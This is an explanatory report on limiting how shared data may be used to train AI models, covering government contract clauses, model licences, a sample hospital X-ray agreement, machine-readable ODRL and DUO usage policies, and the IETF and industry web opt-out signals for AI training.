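A receiver may pass data to someone else without thinking of it as sharing. Under NIH's rule, a researcher who puts controlled-access data into a prompt for a public AI tool has transferred it to a third party and broken the agreement. Data can also leave through connected software. In May 2025 the messaging platform Slack changed its API terms to bar outside developers from training large language models on data obtained through the API, and to restrict bulk copying. Those terms bind the developers. What Slack itself may do with a customer's data depends on that customer's contract.

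Someone who passes data on cannot grant more rights than they have. Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, explain that people who compile a dataset may have rights in how they arranged it, but cannot change the licences on its contents. For example, the texts in Dolma, a large collection for training language models, are not openly licensed, but many people think Dolma is openly licensed because the dataset itself has a permissive licence. A receiver should therefore ask what the provider was entitled to license, as well as read the dataset's licence.

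The usual way to control onward transfer is a flow-down clause, which makes a contractor impose the same duties on its subcontractors. GSA changed its mind twice about how far these duties should reach:

- The March draft made the contractor responsible for every company that provided, operated or licensed the AI system, directly or indirectly, even if that company was not a subcontractor.
- The June draft sorted suppliers into four roles, such as developer and operator, and gave each its own set of duties.
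- The final clause applies flow-down only to subcontractors that handle government data, as Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports.

Suppliers had objected strongly to the wider versions. PSC, a contractors' association, called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download (PSC, 2026). Pullin and colleagues noted that some AI providers might not know they were supporting a federal contract. Will reports that Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia told GSA that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". He seems right about purpose limitation, because a developer that publishes a model and never receives the government's files cannot train on them.

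The final clause also excludes contractors' internal use of AI, which is harder to defend. According to Pullin and colleagues, the June draft could have covered a contractor that put government data through an outside language model to prepare a report. The final version generally does not cover this use unless the government has access to the tool or the contracting officer decides otherwise. Government data can therefore reach an AI supplier without this clause covering it, though other confidentiality duties may still apply.

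CGP (2026), a coalition of companies that sell to the government, complained in August that the clause still departed from common commercial practice. The departure is partly deliberate, since commercial practice includes broad rights to use data to improve services. The final clause also overrides conflicting terms that a user accepts by clicking a button. GSA can insist on these terms because it buys for the whole federal government. A single hospital group may have to accept more of the supplier's standard contract, and should probably focus its bargaining on the permitted task and the ban on other training.

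### Deletion and audit

A promise to delete "the data" at the end of a contract may cover only the original files. GSA's March draft required contractors to delete government data and customised models, along with all copies, backups and derivatives, and to certify the deletion in writing. Morgan Lewis advises customers to look for rights that survive termination, and to ask whether the supplier could retrain or purge a model on request. A clause requiring the supplier to do this offers little protection if the supplier cannot do it.

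Deleting everything can also destroy the evidence of a breach. The March draft required contractors to keep relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident. A deletion clause should similarly exempt training records, so that the provider can check them after the data is deleted.

The draft also required contractors to log and justify each time a person looked at government data, and to give the government tools for recording how they processed it. Under the final clause, the contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours. It must also demonstrate compliance through its subcontracts, written assurances from subcontractors, and records of its checks on them, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Because the contractor and its suppliers produce all of this evidence, it might expose a careless supplier, but a supplier that secretly trained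 a model could produce the same papers as an honest one. Training records would be harder to fake, but a provider with the right to inspect them would need to pay someone skilled enough to read them.

### Licences that forbid particular uses

Developers who publish a model for anyone to download cannot negotiate with each user, so they attach a standard licence. Some of these licences contain behavioural-use clauses, which forbid uses such as spreading disinformation. People often call licences with these clauses Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL).

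McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, studied how developers choose these clauses. They put a licence generator online in March 2024 and analysed the 308 licences people had made with it by May 2025. The generator let users license a model, source code or an application, with ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones. Clauses against deception, breaking the law and malware were the most popular, while those on activities that risk death or injury were the least popular. The researchers suggest that users found it harder to imagine a text model causing physical harm. Users also chose more restrictions for models than for source code.

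They then examined about 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Almost 650,000 of the models had a licence. Of those, 12.1% used a behavioural-use licence and 61.5% an ordinary open-source one. The wording of the restrictions overlapped between licences. The licences or use policies for BigScience's models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma all restrict harassment, for example. Some of the agreement among the generated licences comes from the tool, because users could not remove its ten compulsory clauses. But BigScience, Meta and Google wrote theirs separately, which suggests that developers share some idea of what to forbid.

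Checking whether users obey these restrictions is much harder than writing them. McDuff and colleagues conclude that tools for tracking adherence are "severely lacking". Existing scanners can detect licensed code in a project but are less able to show what the project does with it. Large companies may have the resources to investigate, but a university group that publishes a model probably does not. Fingerprints that identify a model and watermarks in its output might eventually help to trace use. McDuff and colleagues also expect that some developers, unable to detect violations, will deliberately make their models perform badly in certain fields.

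The open-source movement objects to these licences because it holds that everyone should be free to run software for any purpose. Providers who want purpose limitation object that the licences allow too much, since a behavioural-use licence forbids only the uses it lists. Under such a licence, the company could build its fracture model from the hospital group's X-rays, because reading fractures is neither deceptive nor harmful. The hospital group needs a clause that permits only a short list of uses.

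### A clause for the X-rays

The core of the hospital group's agreement might read as follows. "Images" means the 200,000 chest X-rays the hospital group supplies for development, and "Live X-rays" means the chest X-rays it sends from its wards. "Triage Model" means a model whose only function is to sort chest X-rays by how likely they are to show pneumonia.

1. **Permitted use.** The Company may train, fine-tune and evaluate the Triage Model on the Images. It may run the Triage Model on the Live X-rays and return the results to the Hospital Group. It may not use the Images or the Live X-rays for anything else.
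2. **Live X-rays.** The Company may not train, fine-tune or evaluate any model on the Live X-rays. It must delete each one after returning the result.
3. **Derived data.** The same limits apply to anything the Company makes from the Images or the Live X-rays, including labels, embeddings, logs, metadata, synthetic images and de-identified copies. Clause 4 governs the Triage Model itself.
4. **The model.** The Company may keep the Triage Model and supply it to others for pneumonia triage. It may not use the model's parameters or outputs to build any model for another task, and it must bind everyone who receives the model to the same limit.
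5. **Onward transfer.** The Company may pass the Images, the Live X-rays or derived data only to a subcontractor that the Hospital Group has approved in writing and that has accepted these clauses.
6. **Deletion.** Within 30 days of the end of this agreement, the Company must delete the Images, all derived data and every copy or backup, and certify this in writing. It may keep the Triage Model, and must keep the records in clause 7 for two years.
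7. **Audit.** The Company must record every training and evaluation run that uses the Images, including which model it involved. The Hospital Group's auditor may inspect these records, and the systems that produced them, once a year and whenever the Hospital Group suspects a breach.
8. **Precedence.** These clauses override any conflicting terms of the Company or its subcontractors. Clauses 3, 4, 6 and 7 continue after this agreement ends.

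The definition names a task rather than a software version, so the company can replace its triage model with a better one during the agreement. A stricter provider could name the version and require approval for each update, but it would then have to review even routine improvements.

Under clause 4, the hospital group has to rely on the company to enforce the limit against other hospitals once they have the model. If the hospital group could not accept that, it could require the company to run the model on the company's own servers and send customers only the results, so that nobody else received the parameters.

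The parties would also need to agree on what pneumonia triage includes. Under this wording, the company would need a new agreement if it later wanted the model to flag tuberculosis, which can look similar on an X-ray, even though the same radiologists would use the result.

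## Attaching machine-readable terms to a dataset

An engineer who copies the X-rays to a new server may never see the hospital group's contract, and ordinary software cannot check a planned use against clauses in English. A provider can therefore also write its terms in a form that software can read, and keep that version with the dataset. This version, called a data-use policy, sets out the permissions, prohibitions and duties that apply to the data. It can expose a disagreement before any data moves, but it does not replace the contract.

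Providers mostly choose between a flexible language that can express almost any rule and a short list of fixed codes. The usual language is the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. For biomedical research, the best-known codes come from the Data Use Ontology.

### The parts of an ODRL policy

W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* defines a policy as a group of one or more rules. Each rule concerns an action, such as copying or deleting, and usually an asset, which is the data or other resource. A party is a person or organisation with a role in the rule, such as setting it or having to follow it. A permission allows an action, a prohibition forbids it and a duty requires it. A constraint narrows a rule, for instance to one purpose or to the time before a certain date.

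The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a W3C standard from 2018, has no action for training a model. Communities can add terms through a profile, which is an extra vocabulary for a particular field. A W3C group published the first draft of an AI profile on 27 May 2026 (W3C, 2026). The draft, *ODRL Profile AI Vocabulary*, is marked as very early and incomplete. It is meant to bring together several existing vocabularies that overlap and do not work with one another, including those behind preference signals on web pages.

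With the draft's training action, a simplified policy for the 200,000 X-rays might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "Offer",
  "assigner": "HospitalGroup",
  "target": "ChestXrays",
  "permission": [
    { "action": "ai-train",
      "constraint": { "leftOperand": "purpose",
                      "operator": "eq",
                      "rightOperand": "PneumoniaTriage" } },
    { "action": "delete" }
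  ],
  "prohibition": [
    { "action": "distribute" }
  ],
  "obligation": [
    { "action": "delete",
      "constraint": { "leftOperand": "dateTime",
                      "operator": "lteq",
                      "rightOperand": "2028-12-31" } }
  ]
}
```

The "target" is the asset, and the "assigner" is the party that sets the rules. The first permission allows training if the purpose is pneumonia triage. The prohibition stops the company from supplying the images to anyone else. ODRL files list a duty that applies to the whole policy under "obligation". Here, that duty requires deletion by 31 December 2028, 30 days after the example contract ends. The policy also needs a separate permission to delete because the comparison method described below discards a duty to do something that the policy does not permit.

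The first line gives the policy's type. An Offer proposes terms, and an Agreement records who has accepted them. If the hospital group left the type out, software would treat the policy as a Set, and W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2* specifies that a Set grants no privileges to any party.

This policy covers much less than the contract. The hospital group could fairly easily add rules for evaluation and for the live X-rays, but rules for derived data would be harder to add. As of its meeting on 1 June 2026, the group behind the AI profile had yet to write up what happens to data after an AI system processes it (W3C, 2026). For now, the contract has to specify whether the limits on training data also apply to the trained model.

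### Negotiation in data spaces

A data space is a network in which organisations exchange data directly under shared technical rules. *Policy Patterns for Usage Control in Data Spaces* (Dam, Krimbacher and Neumaier, 2023) describes the Mobility Data Space, a German non-profit founded in 2021 for transport data. Its members list their data in a common catalogue but send the data directly to each other. In one example, a transport company shares its vehicles' locations and passenger counts with a firm that analyses traffic.

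Each member runs a connector, software that handles the exchange. The provider attaches an offer to its catalogue entry, and an interested receiver sends a request listing the uses it wants. If the request fits the offer, the connectors record an agreement and the transfer can begin. Otherwise, the receiver can change its request or look for other data. A company that wanted to build a fracture model would learn from the hospital group's catalogue entry, before receiving any images, that it could not use these X-rays.

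ODRL is the common language for these negotiations. The International Data Spaces Association, an industry body, requires it for usage policies in its Dataspace Protocol, according to *Extracting ODRL Policies from Business Process Models* (Manab, Quaranta and colleagues, 2026). But in 2023 Dam and colleagues found no agreed set of policies that the Mobility Data Space's connector could enforce. Implementations still differed in 2026, when Gaia-X, a European association for data infrastructure, proposed a single profile in *An ODRL Profile to join them all for Data Spaces*. Gaia-X also called ODRL's usual format "NOT for normal Humans" and proposed a simpler notation with arrows.

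### Comparing a request with a policy

*Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (Salas, Pareti and colleagues, 2025) describes how software can decide whether a request fits an offer. The European project UPCAST already uses their program for negotiation in data marketplaces.

They treat the request as a second policy and test both policies against events. An event is a record such as "the company trained a model on the X-rays for pneumonia triage on 3 February 2028". A rule matches an event if the event meets all the rule's conditions. Any event that no permission matches is forbidden, even if no prohibition matches it.

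Let *r* be the request and *p* the provider's policy. The request passes if every possible set of events ω that complies with *r* also complies with *p*, written *r* ⊑ *p*. A request may therefore be stricter than the policy but not looser.

Nobody can try every possible set of events. Salas and colleagues proved that, for a core version of ODRL, software can get the same answer by comparing the rules:

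1. **Tidy both policies.** Remove from the permissions and duties anything the same policy prohibits, then remove any part of a duty that it does not permit. The prohibitions can now go, since everything without a permission is forbidden anyway.
2. **Compare permissions.** Every event that the request permits must match a permission in the provider's policy.
3. **Compare duties.** For each of the provider's duties, the request must contain one that is at least as strict.

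Suppose the company asks to train on the X-rays for pneumonia triage until 31 March 2028, and promises to delete them by 30 June. In the first step, the hospital group's ban on distribution does not affect the request. In the second, every training run covered by the request is for the permitted purpose, so it matches the hospital group's first permission. The hospital group set no end date for training, so the company's date only narrows the request. In the third, deleting the X-rays by the end of June meets the end-of-December deadline, so the request passes.

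Suppose the company also asks to train a model that detects rib fractures. The request would then include training runs that no permission in the hospital group's policy covers. One such run is enough for a conflict, so the whole request fails even though half of it was acceptable.

Two other requests would fail for less obvious reasons. If the company asked to train on the X-rays without naming a purpose, the request would cover every purpose, including fractures. If it left out the promise to delete the images, the request would fail at the third step even if the company intended to delete them.

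People can write the same policy in many ways, which makes comparison harder. Salas, Pareti and Konstantinidis (2026), in *ODRL Policy Comparison Through Normalisation*, give the example of a rule that covers ages over 18 and under 65 but splits the range at 33. A request for ages between 21 and 45 fits inside the full range, but neither part contains it, so a program that compared one part at a time would wrongly reject it. Their solution divides the ranges in both policies at every value that either mentions, so the program only has to look for identical pieces. The divided policies can grow exponentially with the number of attributes, such as age, date and place, which gives providers a practical reason to keep their policies short.

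### Fixed codes for biomedical data

The Data Use Ontology removes most of this work by offering far fewer choices. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, a standards body, developed it for datasets about people. A data manager gives each dataset a main code, such as general research use, health and medical research, or research on a named disease. Extra codes can add conditions, such as limiting the data to non-profit users or requiring an ethics committee to approve the project.

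If researchers describe their projects with the same codes that label the datasets, software can match the two. For example, it would match a diabetes project to a dataset open to all health research, but not a cancer project to a dataset limited to diabetes research. It can check thousands of datasets at once, whereas a data access committee, the panel that normally decides who can use the data, reads each application.

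Cabili, Lawson and colleagues (2021) compared such software with a committee in *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight*. They expressed 118 of 123 data-use limits (96%) in the codes, along with all 52 research proposals they examined. The software then agreed with the committee in every case they tested. This is strong evidence that the matching step works, but people first had to turn consent terms and proposals into codes, and a mistake in that coding would lead the software to a wrong answer. The five limits that did not fit the codes would still need a human decision.

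The hospital group could label its X-rays for pneumonia research only, and software would reject requests from a fracture project. But the labels above do not distinguish training a model from running one, or one pneumonia model from another, so a company building a pneumonia chatbot might get the images. It is also doubtful whether developing a commercial triage tool counts as research.

DUO codes seem better for an archive with many datasets and fairly similar requests, and ODRL seems better for a provider that wants to name one model. The two can also be combined, as Pandit and Esteves (2024) did when they extended the codes with ODRL in *Enhancing Data Use Ontology (DUO) for Health-Data Sharing*.

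### AIUP: policies for the finished system

The hospital group's contract also limits what other hospitals may do with the triage model the company supplies to them. *AIUP* (Golpayegani, Esteves and colleagues, 2024) presents an ODRL profile for limits of this kind. In an AIUP policy, the asset is an AI system or component instead of a dataset. Permissions describe its intended uses, prohibitions describe the uses its developer rules out, and duties set conditions for whoever deploys it.

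AIUP describes a use by its domain, purpose, location, AI capability, deployer and the people it affects. Golpayegani and colleagues illustrate this with Proctify, a system that monitors students during online exams. Its policy permits its use on students in education to detect cheating, and requires the deployer to train its staff not to rely too heavily on the results.

AIUP is built around the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to state an intended purpose. The company could use it to permit pneumonia triage in hospitals and forbid insurance pricing. That would help pass the limit on to the next hospital, but the hospital group could not tell from it whether the company had also trained a fracture model on the X-rays. The group therefore needs a policy on the dataset as well. For general-purpose models, AIUP supplies only general terms and leaves the details to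 later work.

### Drafting policies with language models

Most people who negotiate data contracts cannot write ODRL. Language models can translate plain English into it, but their mistakes are easy to miss.

In *From Instructions to ODRL Usage Policies*, Mustafa, Nadgeri and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 12 cases based on a German data space for culture. Some of the errors looked reasonable. A model might invent the term "location", although ODRL's own term is "spatial". Manab and colleagues point out that software that follows the standard cannot interpret a policy containing such an error. Plain-language guidance, worked examples and a correction step improved the results. Mustafa, Nadgeri and colleagues report accuracy of up to 91.95%, but this figure is for a single case, and the fraction printed beside it, 217 out of 336, is about 65%.

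Zhong, Huang and Du (2025) ran a much larger test in *AgentODRL*. They wrote 70 cases and used a language model to expand them to 770. Their system checks each draft against ODRL's formal rules and against a list of points from the original text, then sends errors back for correction. With GPT-4.1, the drafts scored 99.89% for grammar.

A policy with correct grammar can still misstate the original text, so the evaluation also measured meaning. One language model listed the separate points in each original text, and two others scored how well the policy reflected each point. The table shows how far the average scores fell short of 100%. The last column covers texts in which one clause depends on another, as often happens in contracts.

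| Model | Basic method, all cases | Full system, all cases | Full system, dependent clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.4% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.5% | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 49.5% | 27.7% | 38.5% |

Newer models would probably do better, but even small error rates add up over a whole policy. If each point had an independent 2.1% chance of being wrong, about one in five ten-point policies would contain an error. Language models also did the marking, and they may overlook the same things as the drafting model. The hospital group should have someone compare the finished policy with the contract, and should run a few requests that ought to fail, such as one for the fracture model.

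Manab and colleagues' program derives ODRL rules from diagrams of an organisation's working procedures, without using a language model. It produced valid policies for all five diagrams they tried, although it could not represent repeated steps. The method suits an organisation that wants to document its own duties, but it is less useful to a provider that wants to limit a receiver's future products, because those limits do not appear in these diagrams.

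### Terms with more than one meaning

A policy can follow every rule of ODRL and still be ambiguous. *Axis-Aligned Semantics for ODRL* (Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that limits the size at which others may display a 3D scan of a manuscript. Its policy sets three maximum sizes, 1920, 1080 and 50, meant for width, height and depth. ODRL's size term has no place to name the dimension, so software cannot match these limits to another library's request for 2400 by 800. If each dimension has its own term, software can determine that the requested width exceeds the limit and the height is within it. It still cannot check the depth, because the request does not specify one.

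The scope of an action can also be unclear. In ODRL, permission to play something also covers displaying it, but Salas and colleagues consider it debatable whether a ban on playing also bans displaying. The AI profile also arranges its actions in a hierarchy, so the parties could disagree about whether a ban on one kind of AI use extends to another. Iannella's (2026) roadmap for ODRL 3 includes rules for evaluating policies, which might eventually lead all programs to interpret a policy the same way.

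Purposes cause more trouble because ODRL lets a policy name a purpose without defining it. Software treats "PneumoniaTriage" and "PneumoniaSorting" as unrelated unless someone links them, and would reject a request that the hospital group meant to allow. A shared list of terms helps. Esteves and Pandit, in *Bridging DPV and ODRL for Legally-Oriented Usage Control in Data Spaces*, link ODRL to the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), which includes a hierarchy of purposes.

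Shared terms can still be too broad, as in the example in W3C's AI draft, which permits training for DPV's "Research and Development". They may also fail to settle the point in dispute. *Denotational Semantics for ODRL* (Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which the Bavarian State Library allows non-commercial use of German-language manuscripts within Europe. A French archive asks for access from France, in French, for scientific research. The request meets the location condition and conflicts with the language condition, but it is unclear whether it meets the purpose condition, because DPV does not class scientific research as either commercial or non-commercial. The library might assume that research is non-commercial, while a drug company would not.

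The method compares two terms by converting each into the set of concepts it covers and checking whether the sets overlap. If they do, the verdict is "compatible", and if they cannot, it is "conflict". If the vocabulary lacks the information to decide, the verdict is "unknown", and a person has to ask what the other party meant. When the parties use different vocabularies, the method translates between them and returns "unknown" for any term without a counterpart. Two automated theorem provers agreed on all 154 test problems, which supports the logic, but the method still relies on the vocabularies being correct.

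A "compatible" result means only that the requested purpose overlaps with the permitted one. If a dataset is licensed for pneumonia triage, a request for "medical imaging research" would count as compatible, even though it also covers fractures. A provider that wants to limit purposes needs Mustafa and colleagues' separate test, which checks whether one term lies wholly inside another.

### Purposes that software can record but not verify

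Even when both parties agree on what a purpose means, the provider's software cannot detect whether the receiver keeps to it. Dam and colleagues collected 22 common kinds of rule for data spaces and classed each as preventive or detective. Software can enforce a preventive rule by blocking the action, but for a detective rule, logs and audits can only provide evidence of a breach afterwards.

Half of the rules are preventive, and most of these concern things the provider's own connector controls, such as how often a receiver may fetch the data or how much it may take. Rules about purpose, deletion and anonymisation are detective. Evidence of compliance with a purpose rule has to come from the receiver or a third party.

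In the X-ray example, the company requests the images for pneumonia triage, and the hospital group's connector finds a match and sends them. If an engineer later trains a fracture model on the images, the connector cannot stop this. The Data Use Ontology has the same weakness, since its software relies on the purpose that a researcher states. Dam and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could certify a receiver's safeguards, such as encryption, but the certificate would not show which models the company had trained. Controls inside the company's systems could block some forbidden uses, if the hospital group had reason to trust them. Without such controls, the policy mainly helps the hospital group's auditor, who can compare the company's training records with the purpose it agreed to.

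## Stating AI preferences on public web pages

Data-use policies work when the provider and the receiver deal with each other before any data is shared. On the open web, the two sides usually don't deal with each other first, because developers collect pages with crawlers, which are programs that download pages automatically.

Suppose the hospital group also runs a public teaching page with 500 anonymised X-rays, each with a written commentary. It wants students to find the page through search engines but does not want anyone to train AI models on it. It cannot sign a contract with every developer, so it has to post its wishes where crawlers will read them. This machine-readable statement is called a preference signal. It states whether a kind of use is allowed, but does not block anything.

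### What robots.txt can express

Many sites already post instructions for crawlers in robots.txt, a text file at the top level of the site. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published the format as RFC 9309 in September 2022. Each group of rules names a crawler on a "User-Agent" line, then lists the paths that crawler may fetch ("Allow") and those it may not ("Disallow"). If two rules match the same page, the one with the longer path applies. Crawler operators follow the file voluntarily.

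These rules cover only fetching. RFC 9309 has no field for what a company may do with a page once it has a copy. Some developers work around this by running differently named crawlers for different jobs. OpenAI collects training data with GPTBot and pages for ChatGPT's search with OAI-SearchBot, so the hospital group could write:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
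```

A Japanese guide, AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), describes three weaknesses of naming AI crawlers in robots.txt. Each company chooses its own crawler names, so the publisher has to look them up one by one. New crawlers keep appearing, so the publisher has to keep updating the file. And if one crawler collects pages for two purposes, the publisher must accept both or refuse both.

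The method can also fail if someone else downloads the teaching page and passes it to a developer, because that developer may never open the hospital group's robots.txt.

### The AIPREF vocabulary

In January 2025 the IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences (AIPREF) to let publishers state purposes directly. One of its two main drafts defines the purposes, and the other explains how to attach a preference to a page. Neither is a standard yet, and the vocabulary draft opens with a warning that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus.

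Draft 07 of the vocabulary, from August 2026, had only two categories, for training and search. Draft 08 followed on 14 September and added a third, for pages that a model reads while it runs. In that version, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define the categories as follows:

- **train-ai** covers using a page to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model.
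- **ai-use** covers using a page as input to a generative model, unless the user supplied it directly. It would apply when a chatbot retrieves the teaching page to answer a question, but not when a student pastes the commentary into a prompt. The group has not decided what happens if the student pastes only a link.
- **search** covers applications that mainly select pages and send users to them. Results must link to the original, and any excerpts must help users to judge whether it is relevant. Summaries do not count as search.

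The draft's training category covers only generative models, which by its definition exclude models that people use only to classify, rank or score things. The triage and fracture models would therefore fall outside the category. The hospital group could refuse AI training on its teaching page and still have expressed no preference about either model.

Search takes precedence over the other two categories. A publisher cannot allow search without also allowing the search company to train models on the page, provided that the company uses those models and their outputs only for search.

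Keller and Thomson also propose that anyone who distributes a trained model should pass on the preferences attached to its training data, or indicate which uses are consistent with them. This would help with the problem of copies, but the group has not yet decided whether to keep the proposal.

### How software reads a preference

A statement gives each category the value `y` or `n`. Software converts these into "allowed" and "disallowed", and any category without a valid value becomes "unknown". The draft does not specify how a receiver should treat an unknown preference.

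| Statement | train-ai | ai-use | search |
|---|---|---|---|
| `train-ai=y, search=n` | allowed | unknown | disallowed |
| `train-ai=n, ai-use=y, search=y` | disallowed | allowed | allowed |
| `train-ai=n, train-ai=y` | allowed | unknown | unknown |
| `train-ai=y, train-ai, search=n, search="n"` | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| `Train-AI=n, search=n` | unknown | unknown | unknown |

In the third statement, the publisher has entered the same key twice. Only the last value counts, so the permission replaces the refusal.

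The fourth is Keller and Thomson's example of a problem with duplicates. The second `train-ai` has no value, and in this format a key without a value means the logical value "true". The second `search` has its `n` in quotation marks, so it is text. Neither is a plain `y` or `n`, so both preferences become unknown, and a clear refusal of search is lost. Software does not treat this as an error, so the publisher may never find out.

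Capital letters do even more damage. In the last statement, they make the whole line unreadable, including the correctly written refusal of search.

When separate statements about the same page conflict, the most restrictive one applies unless the parties have another way to settle the conflict. A use is disallowed if any statement disallows it, allowed if at least one statement allows it and none disallows it, and otherwise unknown. Duplicates within a single statement are handled differently. A contract can also override a stated preference, so a publisher can refuse training to everyone and then license its pages to one developer.

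### Attaching the preference to a page

The attachment draft adds a "Content-Usage" line to robots.txt. The hospital group could refuse training across its site but permit it for press releases:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=y
```

The group could also send the preference in an HTTP header, the technical information that a server returns with each page. If the group used the header to refuse training on a press release, the refusal would take precedence over a conflicting permission.

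*「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案* (日高, 2026) quotes the draft's rule that preferences in robots.txt apply only to pages that crawlers may fetch. A "Disallow" line therefore expresses no preference about how a page is used. If the hospital group bars a crawler from its teaching page and the crawler's operator gets the page elsewhere, the operator has no preference from robots.txt to apply.

Changes to these preferences also take time to work, because crawlers commonly reuse a saved copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours, according to AI観測ラボ. A new preference does not affect pages that a crawler has already collected.

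Publishers who do not want to wait for the IETF can use the Content Signals Policy, which Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, published in September 2025. Its three categories are similar to the IETF's, but its labels and values are different, so software written for one format may not be able to read the other.

### How the group arrived at three categories

The IETF had expected to finish this work in 2025, and by June the group thought it was nearly done. In September it issued a last call, the final request for objections before a draft moves on, and several participants raised fundamental objections. The draft had a top-level category for all automated processing, with narrower categories for AI training, generative AI training and search. Participants disputed all of them.

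IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) gives the most important objection, which is that AI is "a technique, not a purpose". On this view, a rule against using AI on a page is like a rule against using Python on it. Search engines use AI at many stages, and translation and accessibility tools use it too. A publisher cares more about what someone does with the page than about which software they use.

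At a meeting in Zürich in October 2025, the group tried to define categories by what users see. One covered training foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, another covered any AI output shown to users, and the third covered results with links and word-for-word excerpts. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026) reports that a search company confirmed that even traditional search depends heavily on training models on the pages in its index. This is why permission for search came to include some training. Participants could not agree on a name for the category and temporarily called it "Lederhosen".

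The Zürich plan did not last. By December, the draft covered only foundation models and search. IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), an AI-generated account of the group's March 2026 session, records that the proposal on AI output "fell apart under scrutiny". The chairs now wanted a "minimum viable product", which meant settling the core terms first.

Some participants found this too narrow. The minutes of another March meeting, IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026), quote demands that the vocabulary cover retrieval. Chris Needham of the BBC warned that misattributed answers could damage a publisher's reputation. The new category in draft 08 responds to these demands, but its boundaries are still disputed.

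The objection about techniques still applies to part of the result. Search is a purpose, but "using a page as input to a generative model" is a technique that covers both a screen reader's summary for a blind user and a chatbot that replaces the publisher's site.

### The October 2026 proposal

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a much simpler draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. It adds no new kind of line to robots.txt. Instead, the publisher writes the name of a purpose where the name of a crawler would normally go:

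```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

These rules disallow AI training on the whole site except the press releases, because the rule with the longer path takes precedence. They do not change which pages a crawler may fetch. Google already had a similar option, Google-Extended, a name that publishers can put in robots.txt to control how Google's AI uses their pages, but it works only for Google.

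Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all announced support on the same day. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, sets out what each promised:

- **Microsoft** will honour the signal from 1 February 2027, as it crawls. Sites that rely on its older opt-out, the NoArchive and NoCache tags, must switch by 1 March or lose their protection.
- **Google** intends to support the signal in early 2027. It will also keep pages that refuse training out of Gemini answers that draw on web pages, a use known as grounding.
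- **OpenAI** aims to implement it "in the coming months". In OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, the company adds that its existing crawler controls will continue to apply.
- **Anthropic** has started to implement it but has given no date.

The signal will not affect search rankings at Google or Bing, according to the companies' plans. But Google's approach combines two purposes that the AIPREF vocabulary separates, so a publisher who refuses training may also lose links from Gemini's answers. Phillips (2026) reports in *One Signal, Three Decisions* that a publisher can avoid this by setting Google-Extended explicitly, which brings back the company-by-company rules that the shared signal was supposed to replace.

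### The November debate

In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Alissa Cooper (2026), who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, points out that the proposal has no official status. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and people submit more than 1,000 a year. But she thinks the lack of status may not matter. If the four companies support the signal and publishers adopt it, it could become the usual method whatever the working group decides. She sees a benefit for site owners who are tired of updating long lists of crawlers. Many existing crawlers could also read the new format sooner than "Content-Usage" lines.

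Her main criticism is that the proposal is too narrow. It borrows only the training category, although the industry has shifted its attention to inference. It also has no signal for search, even though two of its supporters, Google and Microsoft, run almost the entire web search market. They could have made it easy for a publisher to accept search and refuse AI training in one place. The criticism seems fair, because a publisher's income depends on people visiting its site, and a chatbot can use a page to answer questions without having been trained on it.

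Competition law came up in the discussion because of the same market power. Participants had already worried in March that search engines might require consent to AI training as a condition of being listed. One participant also predicted that search companies would drop pages their preferred technology could not process, because keeping an older system running would be impractical. A publisher could refuse in theory, but might depend too heavily on search listings to do so.

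On 25 November the group's chairs limited this argument. Nottingham (2026), in *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*, wrote that the group was not a place to allege anticompetitive behaviour or debate market structure, and that the chairs would treat sustained arguments about antitrust as disruptive. Participants may still say briefly that their company's compliance rules keep them out of a discussion, and can take other concerns to the IETF's lawyers. The chairs are probably right that engineers cannot settle legal claims. But the definition of search decides what publishers must give up to be found, so the group will affect the balance of power even if participants don't discuss it.

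### Publishers and the open web

Publishers complain that AI companies take more from them and give less in return. heise online's *Technical measures against the onslaught of AI crawlers* reports that Cloudflare measured a rise of more than 300% in traffic from GPTBot, and that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, needed 50% more bandwidth for bots than in January 2024. Crawlers also bring publishers fewer readers because AI products answer questions themselves. A preference signal could help with the loss of readers if developers obey it. It would do little to reduce bandwidth use because a crawler still downloads the page.

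The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, opposes the AIPREF work. Writing for the EFF, Noble (2026) argues in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that automated access is one of the main benefits of an open internet. Journalists and researchers use it to investigate discrimination and find security flaws, and the Internet Archive uses it to preserve old pages. If some countries make preference signals binding, site owners could gain the power to block this work.

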